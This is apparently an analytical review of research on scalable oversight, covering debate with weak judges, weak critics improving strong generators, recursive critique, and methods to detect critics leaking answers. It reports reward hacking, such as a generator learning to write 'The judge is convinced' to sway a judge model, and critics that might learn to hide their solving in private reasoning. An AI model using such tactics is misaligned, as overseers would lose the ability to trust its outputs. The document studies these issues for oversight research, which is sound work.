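A generator given the critique "The answer is 47" may recheck its working, find the overlap and confirm that 47 is right. Models can sometimes recognise a correct answer they failed to produce, as Davidson and colleagues found with invented facts. A critic that is often wrong can therefore still be useful, as long as the generator adopts its good suggestions and ignores the bad ones.

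The overseer only sees the answer change from 53 to 47. The generator may have recognised the right answer or copied it, and the revision looks the same either way. The two models now agree, but the generator had seen the critic's answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had solved the problem separately. The overseer wanted a critic because she couldn't rely on the generator's answers, and she has the same reason to doubt its revision.

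The refinement scores of CTRL and DeepCritic therefore measure how much the generator gains from a critique. Measuring the overseer's gain requires having a weaker judge accept or reject answers with and without a critic's help.

### Weak judges with strong critics

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran this experiment with models in all three roles. A strong model wrote an answer, a second copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model, the judge, acted as overseer. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, a version of CodeContests with better tests, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few examples, then apply it to a new grid.

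In their version of debate, the critic reads the answer and decides whether to agree with it, so it never has to attack an answer it believes. The generator and the critic then argue for two rounds. The baseline is consultancy, in which the generator defends its answer and there is no critic. The gain from debate is in points of macro-F1:

| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Solve rates, critic and judge | Gain over consultancy |
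|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two results are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The usual premise, that models are better at verifying than at generating, doesn't explain why debate helped in only three pairings, because it held for all five strong models. They solved 60–74% of the problems, and 76–91% of their verdicts as critics were correct. As in *Hard2Verify*, this comparison is an easy test to pass, but all five critics did better than they would have by accepting every answer.

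The gain instead followed the critic's advantage over the judge. The published error rates make it possible to work out roughly how often each judge accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones. Each cell gives the acceptance rate, then the rejection rate:

| Critic | Judge, answer only | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate | Critic's own verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 94%, 35% | 95%, 39% | 95%, 67% | 95%, 73% |
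| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83%, 64% | 99%, 51% | 100%, 78% | 99%, 78% |
| Opus 4.6 | 65%, 60% | 96%, 30% | 99%, 53% | 97%, 49% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95%, 60% | 93%, 58% | 95%, 58% | 96%, 47% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 79%, 68% | 84%, 62% | 88%, 57% | 84%, 63% |

In the first three pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge, and debate brought the judge up to about the critic's level. The judge gpt-oss-20B was already better than its critic at rejecting wrong programs, so it had nothing to gain.

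The Gemini pairing matters most for the argument about unsolved problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight, so if it had judged grids only by re-solving the puzzles, it would have accepted about one correct grid in eight. Instead, it accepted 83% of correct grids when shown only the answer. Its J was about 0.47 without a critic and 0.78 with one. So a critic can help an overseer a great deal on problems she mostly can't solve.

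But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles, and Elasky and colleagues don't separate those it could solve from those it couldn't. The wrong answers do at least come from problems that a copy of the critic had just failed, and the five critics rejected between 47% and 78% of these answers. However, a model that fails once may succeed on its next attempt, so the critic may be able to solve some of these problems.

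#### Checking or trusting

A judge that copied the critic's verdict without reading the argument would also match the critic's score. The scores therefore can't show whether the judges checked the objections or took them on trust.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review a sample of transcripts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own before reaching a correct verdict. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judges had done so in 91–100% of the debates. In the other two, judges did their own work less often when a critic took part, falling from 82% under consultancy to 31% for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. These two judges tended to summarise what the critic wrote instead of testing it.

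These figures are tentative because nobody has compared the labels with a human reviewer's. The definition of checking also includes solving the problem independently and comparing answers, so a judge could count as checking without having tested the critic's objection.

The results for Opus 4.5 also suggest that some of the benefit was reassurance. Compared with seeing only the answer, debate raised its acceptance rate from 65% to 99% and slightly lowered its rejection rate. A critic that agrees with an answer gives the judge no objection to check. The critic's objections mattered more in the comparison with consultancy, where the generator's unopposed defence had cut the judge's rejection rate to 30%.

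In a preliminary test by Elasky and colleagues that comes close to offering a rival answer, a second solution with its own defence was a poor substitute for a critique of the first. Two copies of the strong model, acting as consultants on the programming problems, each wrote and defended a program without seeing the other's work. With Qwen3.5-35B as judge, macro-F1 went from 69.5 with one consultant to 71.7 with two, which could easily be chance, while debate reached 83.3. With Qwen3-4B as judge, adding the second consultant lowered the score from 69.4 to 63.8.

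The benefit depends on the judge's prompt, and it is small when the judge is as good as the critic. A simpler prompt reduced the gain in the first pairing from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly because the judge did better without a critic. The original prompt told the judge to construct its own test of the program, and the judge sometimes invented bugs. Replacing the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic, reduced the gain to 3.3. Both judges scored about 85 when they saw the answer and the critic's opening comment, but the stronger judge already scored 80.1 from the answer alone, compared with 66.1 for the weaker one.

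#### The tree problem

One programming problem gives two numbers, n and s, and asks for a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The root belongs only to its own subtree, and every other node belongs to at least two, its own and the root's, so the sum is at least 1 + 2(n − 1) = 2n − 1. A star, in which every other node hangs directly from the root, reaches this minimum.

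The generator's program rejected only values of s below n, so it let through some impossible requests. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, found no problem and accepted the program.

In the debate, the critic pointed out the minimum of 2n − 1. The judge rederived it and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program answers "Yes" and prints a star, whose subtree sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. The only other tree with three nodes is a chain, whose sizes add up to 6. Neither sum is 3, so the program should have answered "No", and the judge rejected it.

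According to the paper, neither debater had tried this input, so the judge constructed the witness itself. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the same work by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, says the critic provided a concrete failing case. Either way, the critic could object without knowing how to build the right tree for every n and s, and the judge could confirm the objection with three nodes.

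#### The case of n = 0

For another problem, gpt-oss-120B wrote a program that sets m to 1, doubles it until it is at least n, and prints 4m. When n is 0, the correct output is 1. The critic named this input but wrongly claimed that the program prints 0. The program prints 4, because m is never doubled.

The critic's mistake wouldn't matter to an overseer who tried the input, because 4 is wrong too. But the judge, gpt-oss-20B, didn't try it. It wrote a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1. The program has no such rule. The judge then declared the program correct, with a stated confidence of 0.99.

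This critic's witness was about as good as an overseer could get, but it made no difference. If a judge can't be relied on to trace three lines of code, running the program on the input is safer than asking the judge. This would also protect against false objections. In another case, a critic traced a correct program, left out a line that updates a counter, and reported a failure that never happens. When the generator pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the same trace.

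#### The value of a reply

In the three pairings where debate helped, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening comment. Removing everything after it left 94–99% of the judge's verdicts unchanged.

The generator's replies to the critic may matter more when a model trains on the judge's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies training in which a model judge replaces the human raters. With a weakened judge, allowing replies brought accuracy close to what a normal judge achieved without them. When there was no critic, the generator learned to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced", which is a good reason to include a critic whenever the generator can argue for its answer.

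### Weak critics and strong generators

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that critics much weaker than the generator can reliably improve its answers. If they are right, the unsolved set is far less of a worry. They argue that a critic only has to give a direction that isn't misleading, such as that a condition is missing or a boundary case needs checking, and the generator can then make better use of what it already knows. The critic doesn't need to solve the task or find every error.

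They had a strong model answer, a weak model criticise, and the strong model revise:

| Test | Generator | Critic | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.67% | 75.00% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 61.61% | 72.11% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 50.51% | 51.99% |

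On AIME, the critic alone scored 40.00%, so it was indeed much weaker. But the improvement is only from 43 to 45 correct answers out of 60, and a change of random seed can easily move an AIME score by more than that. The GPQA improvement is about three questions out of 198.

The IFEval improvement is too large to dismiss as chance. But Jin and colleagues compare a first answer with a revised one, and neither this experiment nor their later training experiments include a revision without a critique. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. A generator that broke such a rule might well correct the mistake when given the request a second time, whatever the critic had written.

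The score after one revision is 72.11%. Two unaided answers would score only 67.99% even if someone always picked the better one, so more sampling alone wouldn't explain the gain. Revising helps, but how much of the help comes from the critique is unknown.

A further comparison suggests that an overseer may not gain much from a critique. Jin and colleagues took a critique from one attempt at a problem and used it to revise every attempt. In one condition they chose a bad critique, one that had led the generator to spoil a correct answer, wherever such a critique existed. With 16 attempts at each IFEval prompt, the generator alone got at least one right on 77.82% of prompts. The usual critiques raised this to 90.76% and the bad ones raised it to 87.99%, so the bad critiques produced nearly four-fifths as much improvement as the usual ones.

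On GPQA, by contrast, the bad critiques produced no gain. On the same measure, the generator scored 83.84% alone, 90.40% with the usual critiques and 83.33% with the bad ones. The content of the critiques therefore seems to matter on science questions. But this measure counts a question as solved if any of 16 attempts is right, and 16 random guesses on four-option questions would score 99%. A critique that only made the generator switch options more often would raise the score without helping the overseer, who doesn't know which of the 16 answers to accept.

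Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to give, without a critique, the answer it would have given with one. They kept a critique for training only if it passed a relevance check and the revised answer was correct. This is a sensible way to remove bad critiques, but it requires known answers or a program that can check them, so the method can't yet be used on problems that nobody can solve or check.

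On held-out GPQA questions, average accuracy rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67%, then fell to 39.26% by the end of training. The IFEval improvement lasted better, with the score rising from 61.60% to 68.69% by the end.

Weak critics may still be useful to strong generators, and the 8-billion-parameter critic that helped o3-mini fix software issues is better evidence of this. But in the experiments by Jin and colleagues, only the generator gets help. The weak model never has to decide whether the final answer is right, and nothing in the process would help a person decide.

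### Critiques of critiques

An overseer who can't judge a critique could ask another model to criticise it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that criticising a critique is easier than writing one, and that each further level is easier still. If they are right, the overseer could add levels until she reached a critique she could judge.

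The first experiment had 32 participants with bachelor's degrees and used five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered the questions. Others read two answers with their reasoning, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. Still others also read two of these critiques, then critiqued them and gave their own answer. In mathematics, accuracy was 66.29% for participants who only answered, 82.50% for those who critiqued answers and 90.62% for those who critiqued critiques.

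Each level also uses more labour. A critique of critiques rests on two answers and two critiques, so Wen and colleagues count it as five people's work and compare it with majority votes that cost about as much:

| Questions | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 55.80% | 60.78% | 60.94% |
| Mathematics | 81.81% | 86.61% | 90.62% |
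| Chinese reading | 79.69% | 84.38% | 84.38% |
| Figure puzzles | 78.12% | 77.08% | 79.69% |
| Civil service exam | 83.59% | 84.90% | 85.94% |

Most of the 24-point rise in mathematics disappears in this comparison. Across all five sets, critiques of critiques beat the vote among answers by 4.5 points on average and the vote among critiques by 1.6, or about five questions out of 320. Participants worked faster and were more confident at the higher levels on most of the tasks, so the second level may well be easier, but the evidence that it is more accurate for the same effort is weak.

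Wen and colleagues then asked people to judge a model's work on questions that the model answered better than they did. In mathematics, people working alone got 43.75% right, and Qwen2.5-72B got 63.28%. People who read two of the model's solutions got 68.75%. Reading the model's critiques as well raised this to 70.31%, or one more question out of 64. Adding a further level of critique lowered it to 65.62%. Nearly all the benefit came from seeing the solutions. The experiment excluded every question that the model always or never got right, so it provides no evidence about the unsolved set.

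The third experiment used only models. When Qwen2.5-14B was given one right answer and one wrong one, its critique reached the right answer 55.5% of the time, little better than chance. When both answers were wrong, its critique reached the right answer 1.1% of the time. For Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, the figure was 13.6%, and it fell to 4.8% and 2.7% at the next two levels.

The models may have noticed the errors despite these low figures. Every critique has to end with an answer to the original question, and Wen and colleagues pass that rival answer up the chain and score only it. A critic that correctly refuted both candidates but couldn't solve the problem would count as a failure.

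A second critic's job may or may not be easier, depending on what the first one wrote. In the counting problem, one critic wrongly claimed that the generator had counted too many multiples of 3. A second critic could reply that 3 × 33 = 99, and the overseer could settle the dispute by checking that multiplication. But if the first critic had written only "The answer is 47", the second would have to count the multiples again to check it, and so would a third.

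## Tests and training methods that separate diagnosing from solving

A refinement score can't show whether the critic diagnosed the errors or solved the problems and passed on its answers. Where somebody knows the correct answers, a developer can run five more checks:

1. Score the critic only on problems it never solves itself.
2. Compare the revised answers with the critic's own answers.
3. Compare them with revisions the generator makes without a critique.
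4. Remove answers from the feedback and see how much of the gain remains.
5. Report the acceptance rate and the rejection rate separately.

### Two critics with the same refinement score

Suppose a generator answers 100 problems and gets 40 right. One critic solves every problem again. If its answer differs from the generator's, it writes "The answer is" followed by its own answer, which the generator copies. The other critic reads the generator's working and describes any error it finds. Each critic either always or never solves a given problem. All the numbers are invented.

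| | Re-solving critic | Diagnosing critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after revision | 60 | 60 |
| Correct after revision without a critique | 44 | 44 |
| Critic's own answers correct | 60 | 40 |
| Correct after revision, answers removed from feedback | 47 | 58 |
| Correct answers accepted | 34 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 50 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Correct answers accepted, unsolved set | 0 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
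| Wrong answers rejected, unsolved set | 24 of 34 | 33 of 50 |

With either critic, the generator gets 16 more answers right than it does by retrying without a critique. But the re-solving critic's own answers are as good as the revised ones, so the overseer could skip the generator and use the critic's answers. With the diagnosing critic, the revised answers are better than those either model produces alone.

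Removing answers from the feedback cuts the re-solving critic's contribution from 16 to 3. Those 3 come from its verdicts, which the generator can still use to choose which answers to retry. The diagnosing critic keeps 14 of its 16.

The overall acceptance and rejection rates favour the re-solving critic, which has a J of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for the diagnosing critic. On the unsolved sets, the re-solving critic's J is −0.29 and the diagnosing critic's is 0.46. A developer who reported both rates without separating out the unsolved problems would still choose the wrong critic for hard problems.

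### Running the checks on real critics

To find a critic's unsolved set, a developer has to sample the critic's own answers many times. A critic that solves a problem one time in ten will fail 16 attempts in a row 19% of the time, but 64 in a row only 0.1% of the time. The set can include problems the critic occasionally solves, because a pure re-solver's J, s − (1 − s)m, can't exceed its solve rate s. If a critic has a J of 0.3 on problems it solves less than 5% of the time, it must be doing something besides re-solving. The candidate answers should come from a generator that solves some of these problems, or there will be no correct answers to accept.

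To control for what a critic learns by reading a correct solution, the developer could also show it only the final answers. A critic that compares answers should do about as well as before, while one that relies on the steps of the solution should do much worse.

A critic's apparent benefit can shrink when its results are compared with unaided revision. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic by the share of revisions that a judge model preferred to the first answer. GPT-4 preferred revisions made with the trained 7-billion-parameter critic 81.1% of the time, counting ties as half. That is 31 points above the 50% that unchanged answers would score, but only 8.5 points above the 72.6% that the generators scored when they revised without a critic. With the untrained critic, they scored 70.8%. On summaries, the trained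 critic added nothing, scoring 77.4% compared with 77.6% without a critic. The study of weak critics by Jin and colleagues lacked this control.

The control matters for measuring a critic, but not for this kind of training. Yu and colleagues' method and GRPO both compare critiques of the same answer with one another, so subtracting the unaided score from every critique's reward would leave the comparison unchanged.

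Measuring only the accuracy of a critic's verdicts can also mislead. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 critiques. On answers to AIME 2025 problems, the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the generator's accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0% after revision. The researchers conclude that the critic often reached correct verdicts through superficial reasoning.

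They may be right, but the fine-tuned critic may simply have learned to reject most answers. If the test used the generator's answers in their natural proportions, a critic that rejected every answer would have been right about 85.6% of the time. The fine-tuned critic did worse than that. Its acceptance rate on correct answers and its rejection rate on incorrect ones, reported separately, would show whether it had learned to tell them apart.

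### Masking the answer

Developers can remove answers from feedback during training as well as testing. In their main experiments, Choi and colleagues scanned each critic message and masked any span that revealed the correct answer.

With in-place feedback, a second model edits the error directly in the generator's text and deletes whatever depended on it, and the generator continues from there. This works much better than sending the criticism as a message. After nine rounds on the graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 69.1% with in-place feedback and 46.0% with ordinary feedback.

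When the feedback identified the error without suggesting a fix, in-place feedback raised the model's score from 10.3% to 23.0%, about a fifth of the gain it produced when fixes were included. Gemma-3-4B also kept about a fifth of its gain. As with ordinary feedback, most of the improvement came from the suggested fixes, which the mask did not remove.

On logic puzzles, the feedback stated parts of the solution outright, for example that the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice. It corrected up to four cells per round, so the generator could copy the solution a few cells at a time even though the feedback never gave it in full.

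Masking only the correct answer also requires someone to know that answer, and it lets wrong answers through. In the counting problem, the mask would remove "The answer is 47" but leave "The answer is 46". Masking whatever final answer the critic proposes, right or wrong, would be better. It needs no answer key, so a developer could do it on any problem.

### Penalising text that makes the answer predictable

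Searching a critique for the answer "7" won't catch a critic that writes "the answer equals 2³ − 1". *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much a text helps a model predict the correct answer. In its system, ReQueR, a 4-billion-parameter model rewrites a question rather than criticising an answer, and a second model, the solver, answers the new version. Training rewards the rewriter when the solver is right, so the rewriter has the same incentive as CTRL's critic to reveal the answer.

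Let x be the original question, x′ the rewritten one and y* the correct answer. The reward is

R = R_acc − λ · R_leak,

where R_acc is 1 if the solver is right and 0 otherwise, and λ is 1. R_leak is 1 if

PPL(y* | x) / PPL(y* | x′) > 5

and 0 otherwise. PPL is perplexity, which measures how badly a separate judge model predicts the answer. For an answer of one token, it is 1 divided by the probability the judge model gives that token, so the penalty applies when rewriting makes the answer more than five times as probable. A leak that leads to a correct answer then earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as an honest failure.

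In one example, the question is how many real roots p(p(x)) = 0 has, where p(x) = x³ − 3x + 1. The answer is 7. Adding "the answer equals 2³ − 1" reduced the answer's perplexity from 35.81 to 2.05, a ratio of 17.5. Spelling out "seven" gave a ratio of 32.6.

In a test with planted leaks, a threshold of 4 caught 87% of them, and 97% of its alarms were correct. A threshold of 10 caught only half. Zhou and colleagues chose 5, which gave the best balance.

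Without the penalty, validation accuracy rose quickly during training and then declined. Final scores were 0.6 to 2.2 points lower than with the penalty, depending on the solver and the test. The penalty's benefit is modest, but it suggests that leaking is a worse strategy to learn than clarifying the question.

#### What carries over to critics

For a critic, the natural version would compare how predictable the correct answer is with and without the critique, given the same problem and candidate answer. A good diagnosis also makes the correct answer more predictable, but probably only a little when the answer still has to be worked out, because the judge model predicts it in a single pass. "15 is on both lists" would probably make 47 slightly more likely, while "your total is 6 too high" would make it much more likely. This method would therefore tend to penalize feedback that leaves the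 generator little to do, including any diagnosis of the missing equals sign.

It also misses some leaks. Perplexity is never below 1, so the ratio can't be larger than the original perplexity. If the judge model gives the correct option on a four-option question a probability of 25% at the start, the perplexity is 4. No leak can then push the ratio above 5, so the critic could state the answer outright without a penalty. The same is true of a yes-or-no question if the judge model starts at 50%.

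The penalty also doesn't prevent partial solving. One of ReQueR's rewritten questions replaces "the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200" with a series that starts at 102, ends at 198 and goes up in threes. Another original question asks which input would show that a program is faulty. The rewritten version explains that the program loses a match if a different name comes after it, and recommends putting the target name anywhere but last, which leaves the solver very little to do. Zhou and colleagues present both as examples of successful rewriting.

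### Rewarding the verdict and the revision together

RefCritic combines a reward for correct verdicts with a reward for successful revisions, much as Critique-RL's second stage does. The critic gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. When it rejects a wrong candidate, it also gets λ times the share of eight revisions that are correct. Tang and colleagues trained with λ = 0 for 600 steps, so only the verdict counted, then with λ = 1 for 300 more.

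This doesn't remove the incentive to leak. The invented critic from the discussion of CTRL would earn 0.3 on average by leaking solutions and 0.2 by diagnosing faults. If it correctly rejects a wrong answer either way, the verdict reward adds 1 to both, so leaking still earns 0.1 more.

The joint reward also encourages the critic to reject too much. Suppose the critic thinks an answer has probability q of being correct. Accepting it earns q on average, and rejecting it earns (1 − q)(1 + λv). Rejecting is therefore better whenever

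q < (1 + λv)/(2 + λv).

With λ = 1 and v = 0.5, the threshold is 0.6, so the critic should reject an answer it thinks is 59% likely to be correct. The threshold rises as the critic's feedback becomes more successful.

Two other features make leaks less likely. The researchers used rules to filter leaking critiques out of the supervised training data, and the generator sees only the critic's suggestions, not the reasoning behind them.

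The results suggest that leaks learned from the refinement reward play a minor part. These are the Qwen2.5-14B generator's scores after one revision, with a critic built on the same model:

| Critic's reinforcement learning | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| 600 steps, verdict only | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| 900 steps, verdict only | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
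| 600 steps verdict only, 300 joint | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

With the same amount of training, the verdict reward alone produced 76% to 86% of the full gain. That reward gives a critic no reason to leak, although the leaking model in the DeepCritic study leaked without such a reason. Better verdicts alone can improve the revised answers, because the generator revises only what the critic rejects. When Tang and colleagues used a stronger generator, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and built the critic on it, the joint stage changed the scores by −0.7 to +1.2 points.

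For that stronger generator, majority voting was a better use of extra computation than revision. On AIME 2025, it scored 56.3% after revision and 61.6% with a majority vote over eight of its own first answers. The vote also did better on the other two tests. With the weaker generator, revision beat the vote on all three.

ProcessBench gives better evidence that these critics read the working, because comparing final answers helps little there. Training raised the Qwen critic's F1 score from 49.7 to 68.0 and the R1 critic's from 68.8 to 77.1, although neither had labels for individual steps.

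### Requiring a witness within a fixed budget

Masks and leak penalties restrict what a critic may write, whereas the benchmark by Marro and colleagues requires the critic to supply a witness that a verifier can confirm within a fixed budget. If the budget is too small to solve the problem, "The answer is 47" doesn't qualify, because the verifier can't confirm it. A critic that has computed 47 must still find the faulty line in the working.

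Since the verifier never upholds an invalid witness, the acceptance rate is 100%, and J equals the share of wrong answers for which the critic finds a witness. J can fall to zero but not below, even if the critic is very bad at solving the problems.

Real verifiers make mistakes, and a critic that raises many objections gives them more chances to do so. If a verifier wrongly upholds 2% of invalid objections, ten invalid objections will get a correct answer rejected 18% of the time. Marro and colleagues therefore allow a verifier to reject a critique for making too many claims.

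Their experiment used eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics and criticised the other models' answers. The critic and the answerer could debate for up to five turns each before other models judged the dispute. People spent about 90 hours deciding the cases in which the judges weren't unanimous.

Replacing the people with a model, even GPT-3.5, hardly changed the final ranking of the eight models (rank correlations were at least 0.98). This suggests that a weak verifier can often check a strong critic's witness, though the eight models differ so much in ability that many wrong verdicts might not change their ranking much.

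Marro and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for the truth. It agreed with between 88% and 96% of each model's critiques, while the share of answers it judged correct ranged from 16% to 99% across models. They conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them. But a critic in the main stage had something close to a reference solution, because it had written the question and its own answer, and that answer had survived objections from all the other models.

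Marro and colleagues decided against giving each model a separate score as a critic in the benchmark, because an answer may survive criticism either when the question is easy or when the critic misses an error, and the two cases look identical without a witness. The benchmark also drops a question if another model refutes the author's answer, which removes many of the problems that no model in the group can solve.

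### Solving in private, and problems without known answers

Masks and leak penalties don't stop a critic from solving the problem in its reasoning. ReQueR prompts the rewriter to think step by step first and penalizes leaks only in the rewritten question. Training against leaks may therefore teach a critic to hide its answer rather than to critique without solving the problem.

RefCritic's outputs grew during training from about 500 to 3,500 tokens for the Qwen version, and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the R1 version. Tang and colleagues see this as a sign of more detailed critiques, but it could also reflect longer attempts to solve the problem. A developer could limit the length of the reasoning to leave less room for a full solution, but this would also leave less room for careful checking.

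A witness proves that the flaw exists but doesn't show that the critic would have found it without solving the problem. Only a score on the unsolved set can show that, and to calculate that score, someone must know which candidate answers are correct.

This is easy for a weak critic, because stronger models or people can supply the answers. For the strongest critic, the developer needs problems that people have solved and the critic can't, and these get scarcer as critics improve. None of the five checks will work as described on a problem that nobody has solved. A developer could measure how quickly the J of weaker critics falls as problems move further out of their reach, and assume that the strongest critic's J falls the same way. This assumption is a guess, because it applies results from weaker models to a different model on different problems.

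Some tests need no answer key, such as Leike's, which uses planted flaws. Another looks for contradictions between answers. Marro and colleagues collected pairs of answers to the same question that no critic had refuted, and GPT-5.4 classified 160 of the 3,779 pairs (4.2%) as incompatible. If those classifications are correct, each of the 160 pairs contains at least one error that the critics missed.

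The rate was 14–18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that critics miss fewer errors as models improve. But two answers with the same mistake don't contradict each other, and Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models are more likely to make the same mistakes.
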